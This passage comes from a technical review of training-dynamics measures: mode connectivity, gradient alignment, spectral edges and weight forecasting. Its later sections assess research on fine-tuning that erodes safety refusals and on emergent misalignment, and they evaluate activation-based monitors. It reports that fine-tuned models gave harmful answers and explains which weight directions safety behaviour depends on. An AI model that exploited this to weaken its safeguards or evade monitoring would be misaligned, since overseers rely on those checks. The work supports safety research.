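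Measuring the behaviour itself along the line is more direct. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) did this for models trained to answer in French, German or Spanish. In each case, one version was trained on correct answers and another on the outputs of a model instructed to use that language. The behaviour persisted along the line between the two versions in all 33 combinations of model and language, but in none of them along an equally long line in a random direction. Different training methods can therefore lead to the same connected region, though the experiment does not show that models with different behaviours lie in separate regions.

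### What a straight line can miss

Like rescaling, reordering a network's units can put a barrier between two sets of weights that compute the same function. For example, a network with two hidden ReLU units has an output equal to its input if one unit has input and output weights of 1 and the other has input and output weights of −1. Swapping the units doesn't change the function. But halfway along the straight line between the original weights and the swapped ones, every weight is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

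Such permutations probably do not explain the barriers between copies of one network. Kwok and colleagues reordered the units of one copy to match the other as closely as they could, but this did not lower the barriers. Juneja and colleagues also tried to align their models, and the best match they found left every unit where it was. Neither team could rule out a better alignment.

Symmetry is a much bigger problem for networks with different starting weights. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that rotating a transformer's internal vectors or making offsetting changes within its attention heads can also leave its function unchanged. They searched for such transformations of both networks that lower the loss along the line between them. This brought the barrier close to zero for language models with 160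 million weights and left only small barriers for models with billions. A barrier measured without these transformations is therefore weak evidence that models from two pretraining runs work differently.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes a conjecture that two trained networks use different mechanisms if no permutation makes them linearly connected. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) describes a result of this kind as proved. Either way, applying it requires knowing that no suitable permutation exists, which a failed search does not establish. It also does not cover connected networks, which may still differ.

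Checking only the straight line between two models can also miss curved paths of low loss. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between models from their two clusters along which the ordinary loss hardly changed, so the basins are not fully separate. Performance on the shortcut examples still got worse along these paths. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) looks for such paths between independently trained generative and contrastive models. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) points out that a widely used program for these experiments sets the same random seed by default, so two runs start from identical weights unless the user changes the seed. Some older results may therefore concern networks that were less independent than they seemed.

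The absence of a barrier can also be misleading. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) notes that we learn little from it if the two networks are nearly identical. Curvature may also confine a network where no loss barrier does. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) repeated the spawning experiment with a 110-layer image classifier and measured curvature along the low-loss lines between copies. The team argues that changes in curvature along these lines help keep training noise from moving a network freely, and that this effect matters relatively more later in training.

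Vlaar and Frankle tested whether test accuracy is related to how loss changes along the line from a network's starting weights to its final ones, and found no reliable link. Pretraining an image classifier removed the barrier and improved accuracy, but training on less data lowered barriers and reduced accuracy. In some runs with a barrier, they took the weights at its highest point and trained from there. The resulting networks were more accurate than the originals and had no barrier along their own lines. Researchers can also measure loss along this line only after training has finished, so it could not have served as a warning.

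### Language models and random seeds

The early choice of basin is much less well established for language-model pretraining. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes an early phase in which the landscape around the weights becomes flatter, but this local measurement does not identify a basin. No one seems to have run a spawning experiment on pretraining itself yet.

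A language model's sensitivity to small changes does not always fade as pretraining goes on, which complicates the findings from image classifiers. Kwok and colleagues perturbed language models only during fine-tuning, starting from BERT models at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the five tasks, the most heavily pretrained model produced the largest barriers. For OLMo, a more modern language model, longer pretraining also made fine-tuning on school mathematics problems less stable in some cases.

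Comparing models trained with different random seeds gives indirect evidence about how much early chance events matter. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) measured how much such models' next-token predictions differed at each stage of training. After a short initial phase, the predictions quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. They then slowly converged again in all but the smaller models, with larger models converging faster. Predictions agreed most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the".

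Van der Wal and colleagues likewise report highly consistent training across the PolyPythias seeds, apart from some outlier runs. If early training strongly limited the final model, we would expect larger and more lasting differences between seeds. But average predictions and standard tests could easily miss differences like those Juneja and colleagues found, which were half a percentage point on ordinary sentences and 20 points on difficult ones. Testing the seeds for particular shortcuts would be more informative, and the outlier runs would be a good place to start.

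### Connectivity as a warning sign

The spawning experiments above compare copies of a network to find when it stops being sensitive to chance. They do not test whether a change in connectivity comes before a change in behaviour. In the image classifiers, sensitivity to chance ends in the first few per cent of training, or within the first fifth for the ImageNet networks. Like the end of warm-up in Billa's networks, this would come before almost any ability that appears later, whether or not the two are related.

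Fort and colleagues' measurements are the most relevant to timing. They followed the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a small change to the weights affects the network's outputs on different examples. The kernel changed fastest while the barrier between copies was falling, and slowed once the barrier had vanished. The network also learned useful features during this period, so the basin and the features seem to develop together. Researchers can measure how fast the kernel changes during a single run, without training copies to the end.

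Juneja and colleagues come closest to making a forecast. At three stages of fine-tuning, they compared 100 models trained to recognise duplicate questions. Models near the centre of a cluster moved further into it as training went on, while some near the boundary moved from the smaller cluster to the larger one. They conclude that a model's early position may reveal its final strategy.

This result is promising, but it predicts where a model will end up, not when its behaviour will change. Three stages are too few to show whether the drifting models changed cluster before they changed strategy. The method also needs a population of models, because a model's cluster depends on its barriers to the others. Comparing all pairs at three stages took about 340 GPU-hours, while the fine-tuning took 500.

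A version that needs less compute may be possible. In Zhou and colleagues' VGG-16 runs, the barrier between the original and a copy perturbed early in training appeared once training had passed step 2,500, about 4 per cent of the full run. One could therefore train pairs of copies briefly from several checkpoints, using many seeds, and measure the barrier on examples of one ability. If seeds whose copies stop separating at later checkpoints also acquire the ability later, connectivity would provide some information about when the ability appears. The forecast would still have to be more accurate than one made by simply testing each early checkpoint on the difficult examples.

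## Gradient covariance and the spectrum of weight updates

Measuring barriers usually requires training extra copies of a network. Gradients and weight changes are easier to study because every ordinary run produces them. The effective rank of the gradient covariance changed before behaviour in only about half of Billa's February cases. Other researchers have measured how closely the gradients of different examples agree, and how regular the weight changes are from one checkpoint to the next.

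### Agreement and conflict

Suppose a batch contains two examples whose gradients both have length 1, and the network takes a gradient descent step using their mean and a learning rate of 0.1. For a small step, each example's loss falls by about 0.1 times the dot product of its own gradient with the mean. If the gradients are 60 degrees apart, each loss falls by about 0.075, compared with 0.1 for a step using only that example's gradient. At 150 degrees, the gradients mostly cancel and each loss falls by only about 0.0067.

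When one example's gradient is longer, the update can increase the other example's loss. If the first gradient has length 2 and the angle is still 150 degrees, the first loss falls by 0.113 and the second rises by 0.037.

The total variance of the gradients, which is the sum of the eigenvalues of their covariance, reflects this disagreement. For the two gradients of length 1, it is 0.25 at 60 degrees and 0.93 at 150 degrees. Two gradients differ from their mean along a single line, so the effective rank of the covariance is 1 at both angles and does not reflect the disagreement. Billa's result therefore provides little evidence about whether agreement between examples comes before a new ability.

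For larger batches, a common measure is gradient alignment, the average cosine over all pairs of gradients. If $N$ gradients of length 1 have an average cosine of $c$, the squared length of their mean is

$$\frac{1+(N-1)c}{N}.$$

With 32 examples, this is 0.03 when $c=0$ and 0.32 when $c=0.3$, so the same learning rate lowers the average loss about ten times as fast in the second case. Alignment cannot fall far below zero, because even when the 32 gradients cancel completely, the average cosine is $-1/31$, or about −0.03. A value near zero could therefore mean that the gradients are unrelated or that they cancel.

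### The break-even point

An early study of gradient covariance over training came from Jastrzębski, Szymczak and colleagues (2020), in *The Break-Even Point on Optimization Trajectories of Deep Neural Networks*. They proposed that curvature and the largest eigenvalue of the gradient covariance rise together at the start of training, until the steps become unstable along the steepest direction. For a training set much larger than the batch, training along that direction is stable while

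$$(1-\eta\lambda)^2+\frac{\eta^2s^2}{S}\le 1.$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ the sharpness, $S$ the batch size, and $s$ the standard deviation of the curvature across examples. The break-even point is the first step at which the left side reaches 1. This happens at $\lambda=2/\eta$ with full batches and at a lower sharpness with smaller batches. If $\eta=0.1$ and $s=30$, the sharpness limit is about 19.5 for batches of 100 and 13 for batches of 10.

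The theory predicts that a higher learning rate or a smaller batch keeps both quantities lower. In a small image classifier, reducing the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the peak of the largest covariance eigenvalue from 0.68 to 3.30 and peak sharpness from 26 to 211. Reducing the batch size from 100 to 10 roughly halved the peak total variance, from 10.9 to 5.6, with both networks measured on batches of 128. The peaks came early, at around 60 per cent training accuracy. Differences in training speed do not seem to explain the result, because the run with the lower learning rate had the larger covariance eigenvalue even at equal accuracy.

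Later work explained much of this. The two sharpness peaks are slightly above their respective $2/\eta$ values of 20 and 200, as expected at the edge of stability. Jastrzębski and colleagues had assumed that instability pushes the curvature back down, and the self-stabilisation equations later explained this effect.

The evidence is weaker for the idea that early settings determine the rest of the run. Most of the comparisons used different learning rates throughout, so they could not isolate the effect of the early phase. Cohen and colleagues also showed that cutting the learning rate later in training can move sharpness to a new level. The break-even point is therefore better evidence that training settings control the geometry than that the geometry predicts behaviour. Comparisons of gradient covariance between runs need matched learning rates and batch sizes.

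### Alignment before the loss falls

In one experiment, gradients seemed to align just before a network started to learn. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model, to forecast numerical time series. They compared the pretrained model with a copy trained from random weights, and measured gradient alignment on 32 held-out series at each checkpoint.

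In the pretrained model, gradient alignment was high from the first step and the loss fell immediately. In the randomly initialised model, alignment stayed near zero until some point between steps 64 and 256, when the loss also began to fall. The team concludes that effective training requires gradient alignment, and that pretraining on language provides it.

The pattern is striking, but it doesn't show that gradient alignment rises before loss falls. The two changes are described as happening at the same point, and in a separate test on a sine wave, gradient coherence jumps near step 300. The learning rate was also warming up early in training, which may have affected when alignment rose and loss fell. Comparing a pretrained model with a random one doesn't isolate the effect of alignment either, since the two differ in almost everything else. A better test would be to train networks from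 many random seeds and check whether those whose gradients align later also start learning later.

### Conflict and the slowdown of language models

Roger and colleagues relate the flat start to an explanation of slow learning in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). Mircea and colleagues trained language models with 14 to 472 million weights and found that the loss fell quickly until about step 5,000 or 6,000, then much more slowly. They attribute the slowdown to "zero-sum learning", in which improving the predictions for some tokens makes others worse.

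They measure the cancellation by comparing the total change in loss with the sizes of the separate changes:

$$D=1-\frac{\left|\sum_i\Delta\ell_i\right|}{\sum_i\left|\Delta\ell_i\right|},$$

where $\Delta\ell_i$ is the change in loss on token $i$. If the losses on four tokens change by −0.3, −0.2, +0.2 and +0.1, the changes sum to −0.2 and their sizes to 0.8, so $D$ is 0.75. The size of the change in average loss is then exactly $M(1-D)$, where $M$ is the average size of the changes. During the slowdown, $M$ fell from 0.75 to 0.5 and $D$ rose from 0.5 to 0.95. The change in loss therefore shrank fifteenfold, from 0.375 to 0.025, and cancellation accounted for a factor of ten.

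This breakdown helps explain why progress slowed, but it gives little support to using $D$ to predict a slowdown. Mircea and colleagues report that $D$ began to rise sharply just before the slowdown. To smooth out noise, they calculated $D$ from the change in loss between step $t$ and step $2t$. If they date each value by the start of its interval, the value for step 3,000 reflects changes in loss up to step 6,000, when the slowdown had already begun in most of their models. The apparent lead could come entirely from how they dated the values.

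The same formula, applied to the gradients one weight at a time, peaked at the same time as the slowdown, so it gave no clear advance warning. Its value was also high from the start, but unrelated gradients give a high value too, so the examples' gradients were not necessarily opposed. For $N$ unrelated examples with normally distributed gradients, $D$ is about $1-1/\sqrt N$, or 0.9 for 100 examples and 0.99 for 10,000.

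A monitor that used only average gradient opposition would also rank models of different sizes in the wrong order. Larger models had more opposition on average, yet their token losses cancelled less after the slowdown and they learned faster. The researchers suggest that larger models have more weights along which examples can still agree.

The two studies also describe different parts of training. In the time-series experiment, a network made no progress until its gradients aligned. In the language models, learning was fast at first and cancellation increased later. Near-zero alignment at the start may mean that a random network has not yet learned anything its examples have in common, rather than that improving on one example makes it worse on another.

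In the language models, sharpness along the update direction did peak and begin to fall before the slowdown. The researchers used this to argue against overshooting as the cause, and left the relation between sharpness and zero-sum learning for later work.

### The spectral edge

Weight changes between checkpoints combine the effects of many gradient steps, so they can show whether the weights keep moving in a few consistent directions. Xu measures this with the "spectral edge". The Granger tests of this measure, discussed earlier, illustrate how much the window size matters.

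The calculation takes a window of $W$ successive weight changes and computes the dot product of every pair, which gives a $W\times W$ matrix. The square roots of its eigenvalues are the singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$, and the calculation divides each one by the next. The largest ratio marks the boundary between consistent movement and noise. If the singular values are 10, 8, 3, 2.8 and 2.5, the ratios are 1.25, 2.67, 1.07 and 1.12. The largest comes after the second singular value, so two directions count as consistent movement. The window then moves forward by one checkpoint.

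Xu applied this to a 51-million-weight transformer, trained on simple children's stories using four seeds, and to one run of the 124-million-weight GPT-2. Checkpoints were 200 steps apart. After subtracting a cubic trend from both series, Xu correlated the ratio with the validation loss at a range of lags. A positive lag in the table means the ratio changed first.

| Model | Window $W$ | Ratio | Lag of peak, in checkpoints | Correlation |
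|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 million | 10 | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | −1 | −0.74 |
| 51 million | 15 | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | −2 | −0.09 |
| 51 million | 20 | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | +1 | −0.55 |
| 51 million | 25 | $\sigma_2/\sigma_3$ | +4 | −0.15 |
| 124 million | 10 | $\sigma_3/\sigma_4$ | −1 | 0.87 |
| 124 million | 20 | $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ | 0 | 0.80 |
| 124 million | 30 | $\sigma_1/\sigma_2$ | +2 | 0.88 |

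The ratio's correlation with the loss was negative in the smaller model and positive in GPT-2. The sign also changed within runs. In all four seeds of the smaller model, the ratio rose, levelled off and then collapsed, and during the collapse its correlation with the loss was strongly positive. Someone monitoring the ratio could not tell from a rise whether to expect the loss to rise or fall.

The shift from negative to positive lags is also weaker evidence than it looks. The smaller model's figures match those of a single seed. With a window of 10, the correlations in the other three seeds were between 0.19 and 0.50 in magnitude, and the loss changed first in all of them. The peaks of −0.09 and −0.15 are too small to identify a lag. Even the strong correlations at longer windows rest on little independent data, because neighbouring windows share all but one of their weight changes. Only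 two non-overlapping windows of 20 fit into the smaller model's 50 changes, and fewer than two windows of 30 fit into the GPT-2 run.

The GPT-2 rows also don't follow a single quantity, because Xu ranked the ratios by their correlation with the loss and reported the best one for each window. The ratio that led by two checkpoints is therefore different from the one that lagged. When Xu instead located the edge by the largest ratio, the edge fell after the first or second direction, depending on the phase of training.

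Leakage from later weight changes alone could also produce the shift, because Xu dates each window by its first change. In the smaller model, lengthening the window from 10 to 25 moves its centre 7.5 checkpoints later, which is more than the five-checkpoint shift in the peak.

The collapse in the smaller model has the same problem. It came at about step 7,500 in all four seeds, and the validation loss stabilised at most 200 steps, or one checkpoint, later, whereas each window spans ten changes between checkpoints. Because the collapse came at nearly the same time in every seed, it is also unlikely to explain differences between runs.

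### Forecasting the weights themselves

If weight changes were highly regular, researchers could forecast a network's weights and perhaps what it would soon be able to do. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) tested whether the weights could be forecast, using image classifiers and public Pythia checkpoints.

Their simplest measure is sign agreement, the share of weights whose latest change has the same sign as their net change over the next five checkpoints. Chance agreement is about 50 per cent. Another measure is the fraction of the coming movement, by length, that falls outside the directions of the last five changes. A lower fraction means that recent changes better predict later ones.

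This measure has to be compared with chance, because five past changes will cover part of any movement. In a group of 16 weights, the past changes span five of 16 dimensions, so a random movement would typically have $\sqrt{11/16}$, or about 83 per cent, of its length outside them. The median for the main weight matrices of the image classifiers was 81.5 per cent. In 31 per cent of groups, the figure was below the 70 per cent cut-off and the movement looked predictable, but the researchers estimated that about 25 of those 31 percentage points were due to chance. They made this estimate by shuffling which weights belonged to which group while keeping each weight's own history.

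Most of the remaining predictability was in small parts of the networks. Biases and normalisation weights were consistently more predictable than the large matrices, but they make up less than 0.1 per cent of the weights in Pythia-70M. When the researchers grouped the matrix weights by function, such as one attention head at a time, about 6 per cent of the measurements showed clear predictability, and the predictable groups mostly changed from checkpoint to checkpoint. Sign agreement for the matrices in Pythia-70M fell below 50 per cent early on, so a weight that had just increased was slightly more likely to decrease next.

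The correction for chance can produce a false event. Between steps 19,000 and 20,000 of Pythia-70M, the number of predictable groups in one set of attention weights fell from 51 to 3. Their median measurement barely changed, from 0.9959 to 0.9952, but the chance threshold fell from 0.99 to 0.72, apparently because about 1 per cent of the weights had started making large, coordinated movements and dominated the shuffled groups. Something changed in the network, but these groups did not suddenly become less predictable. Publishing the measurement and its chance level separately, as Wang and colleagues do, makes such cases easy to spot.

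Among image classifiers with the same architecture, those with more predictable weights, as measured by sign agreement, tended to have lower test accuracy. The median rank correlation was −0.71 across five architectures, but this figure is rough because each correlation used only four to seven training methods. In a more controlled comparison, doubling the weight decay raised predictability but lowered accuracy from 75.5 to 70.7 per cent. Weight decay pulls every weight steadily towards zero, and this movement is easy to forecast but gives no information about what the network is learning.

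### What these measures add to the loss curve

Gradient alignment and the loss curve carry overlapping information, almost by construction. Under plain gradient descent with small steps, each step lowers the loss by roughly the learning rate times the squared length of the mean gradient, and that length depends partly on alignment. Alignment should therefore change when the slope of the loss does, before the loss itself has visibly changed. Suppose alignment rises at step 100 and the loss then falls by 0.001 per step. An analyst who dates learning from a drop of 0.1 will find that alignment led by 100 steps, though the slope changed at the same time as alignment. To show that alignment gave an earlier warning, the analyst would have to compare it with the slope.

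Ordinary training logs also contain some of the information in the weight changes. Wang and colleagues combined the fall in loss, the learning rate and the gradient's length into a single number that had a correlation of 0.80 with sign agreement across their image-classifier runs. In the language models of Mircea and colleagues, ranking the six model sizes by their loss at step 32 gave nearly the same order as ranking them by their later loss, without any measurement of conflict.

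Xu found that, with a window of 10, the validation loss explained 88 per cent of the variation in GPT-2's spectral edge. The remaining 12 per cent still helped to forecast the loss ($p=0.018$). This is the right kind of test, but it does not remove the problem of windows that include later weight changes. The spectral edge also responded within 200 to 400 steps when the training text changed, but the validation loss had already dropped from 3.29 to 3.16 by the first checkpoint after the change. Xu acknowledges that the measure has no practical advantage over the validation loss at this scale, and expects it to be more useful in grokking.

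Sign agreement in Pythia-410M is the best candidate for information that the loss curve does not provide. It stayed at about 44 per cent between steps 60,000 and 85,000, then rose to 48 or 49 per cent by about step 111,000, while the smoothed training loss fell throughout with no turning point. In the 70- and 160-million-weight models, a similar rise came near the point where the loss stopped improving, so the loss curves alone would not have suggested a pattern common to all three models.

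Calculating sign agreement at one checkpoint requires the next five, so each value is available 5,000 steps late. A rise lasting more than 25,000 steps could still be useful, but Wang and colleagues do not connect it to any change in what the model can do. If the timing of the rise varies between the PolyPythias seeds, researchers could test whether it is a better predictor of when an ability appears than the loss on examples of that ability.

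## Fine-tuning that changes safety behaviour

Most of the measures so far were tested on networks learning something new. Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can also remove existing behaviour. A language model that refuses dangerous requests may refuse fewer of them after fine-tuning, even if the new data are harmless. Researchers can measure the loss landscape around such a model before fine-tuning begins, so a geometric measure that predicted this change would be especially useful.

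### How curvature could steer training towards harm

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, start from evidence that safe behaviour depends on a small part of a model's weights. They describe this dependence with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which averages products of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities, here on examples of safe responses. If the model starts out optimal on those examples, a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights makes it worse at them by about

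$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta.$$

The eigenvectors of $F$ with large eigenvalues are the sensitive directions. Unrelated fine-tuning should rarely move the weights along them by chance. If 100 out of a billion directions are sensitive, on average one ten-millionth of a random change's squared length lies in those directions.

A developer could also check that the first fine-tuning gradient has no component along the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues argue that this first-order check can miss the danger, because the gradient changes as the weights move. If $t$ is the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the path for small $t$ is

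$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx -t\,g+\tfrac12 t^2 Hg,$$

where $g$ and $H$ are the gradient and Hessian of the fine-tuning loss at the start. Even if $g$ avoids the sensitive directions, $Hg$ may not.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, $x$ and $y$, which both start at zero. The fine-tuning loss is $-x-xy$, and the damage to safe behaviour is $\tfrac12y^2$. The first gradient moves only $x$, so the first-order check predicts no damage. But once $x$ is positive, the gradient also pushes $y$ upwards. After a short training time $t$, $y$ is about $t^2/2$ and the damage is about $t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by about 16.

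The paper's Alignment Instability Condition requires that a few directions account for nearly all of $F$, that $g$ has almost no component along them, and that $Hg$ has a substantial one. The paper concludes that, under this condition, damage grows at least in proportion to $t^4$ early in fine-tuning. This could explain why safety seems to change little at first and then fail suddenly, even though the underlying process is smooth.

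However, the proof has a gap. It bounds the error of the quadratic approximation only by a term in $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small, so the lower bound it gives can be negative. A small change to the example shows why this matters. If the damage is $\tfrac12(y-\tfrac12x^2)^2$ instead, the curvature at the start is the same and the condition still holds. But the valley of safe weights bends in the same direction as the training path, so the damage grows only like $t^8/128$. At $t=0.5$, it is about 0.00003, compared with 0.008 before. An appendix to the paper allows for sensitive directions that rotate during training, but only if the push from $Hg$ outweighs the rotation. The claim that damage is "structurally inevitable" is therefore too strong.

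The theory also gives less reason to expect an early warning than the $t^4$ law might suggest. In the first version of the example, the displacement $y$ reaches half its final value 71 per cent of the way through training, and the damage reaches half its final value at 84 per cent. The damage reaches its halfway point later only because it is proportional to the square of the displacement at the same moment. Tracking the displacement could still help if safety tests are too noisy to detect small amounts of damage.

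The component of $Hg$ along the sensitive directions is a better candidate for a forecast, because it can be measured before fine-tuning starts. Springer and colleagues propose estimating it but think the second-order calculation takes too much compute. They may be overestimating this, since $Hg$ is a single Hessian-vector product, an operation already used to estimate sharpness. Finding the sensitive directions is probably harder than computing $Hg$.

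### What the experiments tested

Springer and colleagues tested two parts of this account on language models with 1.7 and 3 billion weights. They first estimated $F$ from 100 safe responses, one weight matrix at a time, after randomly compressing the gradients to 4,096 numbers. A few eigenvalues were much larger than the rest, as the theory requires. But if each response contributes one gradient, the estimate of $F$ can have at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues out of 4,096, so some of this concentration was guaranteed.

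They then fine-tuned both models on seven datasets and calculated an overlap score, $\Delta W^\top F\,\Delta W$, from the compressed weight changes $\Delta W$. When they trained all the weights, openly harmful data and bad financial or medical advice gave higher scores than benign data, but the score for a set of ordinary-looking instructions selected because they damage safety did not clearly differ from the benign scores.

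The score did not clearly track harmful behaviour under low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. The team suggests that LoRA introduces new dominant directions that the original $F$ doesn't capture. LoRA did not always damage safety either. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, the larger model scored 1.11 before fine-tuning and 1.10 after LoRA training on school mathematics or dialogue summaries.

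These results support a link between sensitive directions and damage, but the experiments did not test the proposed mechanism. Harmful-advice data may push the weights along the sensitive directions from the first step, in which case curvature isn't needed to explain the overlap. The experiments measured neither $Hg$ nor the growth of damage over time. The overlap score is also calculated from the final weight change, and doubling that change quadruples the score. Calculating the score at every checkpoint and dividing it by the squared length of the weight change so far would show whether the direction of the change gives any warning of damage.

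Other measurements also indicate that safety depends on few directions, but they complicate the claim that those directions are sharp. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that the Fisher matrix for safety was concentrated in fewer directions than the one for general usefulness, but that safety training had made the curvature for safety much smaller. After fine-tuning on benign data, this curvature rose again in some layers near the output and stayed low through most of the middle layers. The paper compared models before and after fine-tuning, so the rise in curvature could be either a cause or a consequence of the lost refusals.

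*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the directions in which training on secure and insecure code moves a model's weights. The model kept its general knowledge over a similar distance in both directions, but it kept its safety behaviour over a much shorter distance in the insecure-code direction. This helps explain why training on insecure code does more damage to safety, but it does not predict that damage in advance, because the directions come from models that have already been fine-tuned.

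### A landscape that keeps its structure

Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that fine-tuning hardly disturbs the landscape on harmful content. They moved the weights of a model with 8 billion weights along two directions, over a grid of 20 by 20 points, and measured the loss at each point. They then estimated the curvature at each point and calculated how strongly the two maps of curvature, from before and after fine-tuning, correlated:

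$$\text{difference}=(1-|\text{correlation}|)\times100\%.$$

Under LoRA, the difference was 12.8 per cent on harmful content and 72.0 per cent on general data, corresponding to absolute correlations of about 0.87 and 0.28. In the paper's main comparison, which does not state the fine-tuning method, the differences were 1.5 and 20.4 per cent. The team concludes that fine-tuning leaves the model's safety mechanisms in place but makes them less dominant.

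The metric supports only the narrower conclusion that the two maps have a similar pattern. It uses the absolute value of a correlation, so it would not change if every curvature in one map doubled, or if every valley in that map became a hill of the same shape. The maps cover two directions out of billions and use 32 examples at each point. Both directions are randomly rescaled versions of a gradient, so they are close to perpendicular only if the scaling factors average about zero.

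The model's behaviour changed much more than you would expect from these figures. After LoRA fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the rate of harmful responses rose from 1.4 to 25.5 per cent in a closely related 8-billion-weight model, and from zero to more than 20 per cent in two others. A measure that stays nearly constant through a change of that size would not give reliable warning of it. It may still be useful for repair, since Bach and colleagues used curvature to choose corrective updates that reduced the first model's rate from 25.5 to 3.0 per cent.

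The preserved pattern is compatible with the sensitive directions in Springer and colleagues' theory. A quadratic loss has the same curvature everywhere, so a model can move uphill in a high-curvature direction and lose its safe behaviour while the curvature around it stays the same. Detecting this would require tracking the model's position rather than the curvature.

### When broad misbehaviour begins

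Fine-tuning can also cause misbehaviour far outside the subject of the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that models trained to write insecure code gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) reproduced this with a very small LoRA addition, which made the weight changes easy to follow. They reported a sharp transition during training, when the gradient norm peaked and the added weights changed direction.

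Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated this analysis on a model with 14 billion weights. They trained it on bad financial advice, then on good advice, then on bad advice again, in phases of about 700 steps. To detect a turn at step $t$, they calculated the cosine of the angle between two directions from the current weights, one towards the weights five steps earlier and the other towards the weights five steps later. The cosine is −1 if the weights move in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. It is near zero if successive movements are unrelated, so a rise from −1 may mean only that training has become noisier.

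The gradient norm and the cosine both spiked near step 200 of the first phase, but the rate of misbehaviour had already risen soon after training on bad advice began. The cosine did not spike again in the later phases, where the direction of the weights fluctuated throughout, whether the model was getting better or worse. The gradient norm also spiked at about steps 700 and 1,400, when the training data changed, but a developer would know about those changes without measuring the gradient norm.

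This is evidence against a reliable geometric signature, but it is weaker because Rao and colleagues compare the turn in the weights from the smallest LoRA setting with misbehaviour from a larger one. They do report similar fluctuations in both. Measuring the weights and the behaviour in the same runs, over several seeds, would show more clearly which changes first.

Even a reproducible turn might reflect some change in the model other than misalignment. *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs* (Arnold and Lörch, 2025) divided the overall change in a model's outputs into separate aspects. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), which summarises the result, alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the change and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked. A large movement of the weights could therefore come before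 misalignment because it reflects the change in style.

Schreiber and Goldstein tracked models' progress on the narrow task and their broader behaviour over 40 steps of training on insecure code. Only two of 12 openly available models became misaligned with both seeds, and three others with one. In these seven runs, the models had learned an average of 93 per cent of the narrow task by the last checkpoint before a significant loss of alignment. Progress on the task is therefore a simple behavioural warning sign, and any geometric measure should have to predict misalignment better than it does.

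The last safe checkpoint came anywhere from step 8 to step 36. For one model with 235 billion weights, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A geometric forecast would need to predict differences like this between seeds.

Training loss is another simple baseline. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the narrow data fell. They also varied the learning-rate schedule for one model and dataset, looking for runs that behaved better at a similar or lower loss. The largest improvement shrank as they tested more responses, which suggests that it was mostly noise. They found no sign that any schedule had led the model to a safer minimum. If none did, knowing which minimum the model was approaching would have done little to improve predictions of misalignment based on the loss in these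 runs.

### Activations as an alternative

Changes in a model's activations currently indicate emergent misalignment more accurately than training loss or the size of the weight changes. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) defined seven directions in the activations for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They tracked how far four models moved along these directions during LoRA fine-tuning, and fitted a statistical model on four datasets to estimate the rate of misaligned answers from this movement. The table gives results on three other datasets, where a checkpoint counted as dangerous if the measured rate was above 6 per cent.

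| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Movement along the seven directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Overall size of the activation change | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Total size of the weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

Training loss does much worse here than Zhang and colleagues' results might suggest, probably because they compared runs on the same dataset, while this monitor had to work on new datasets. One of these did not cause misalignment, so a low loss on it was no reason for concern.

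The monitor was accurate but rarely early. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, it gave its first alarm before the misbehaviour crossed the threshold in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in four. The mean lead was 0.4 steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart. This is roughly as expected, because the researchers fitted the monitor to the current rate of misbehaviour, and a perfect monitor of the current rate would have no lead. Fitting it to the rate several checkpoints later would test prediction more directly. The five false alarms hint that this could work, since they all came from runs that later became dangerous.

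In a separate comparison, Nghiem and colleagues trained each model on the same prompts with either dangerous or harmless answers. In two of the four models, harmless training moved the activations 65 to 72 per cent as far as dangerous training but left misalignment below 0.5 per cent. Someone monitoring only distance could easily mistake one kind of training for the other. None of these baselines measured curvature, so the experiment doesn't show whether sharpness or the LLC would do better.

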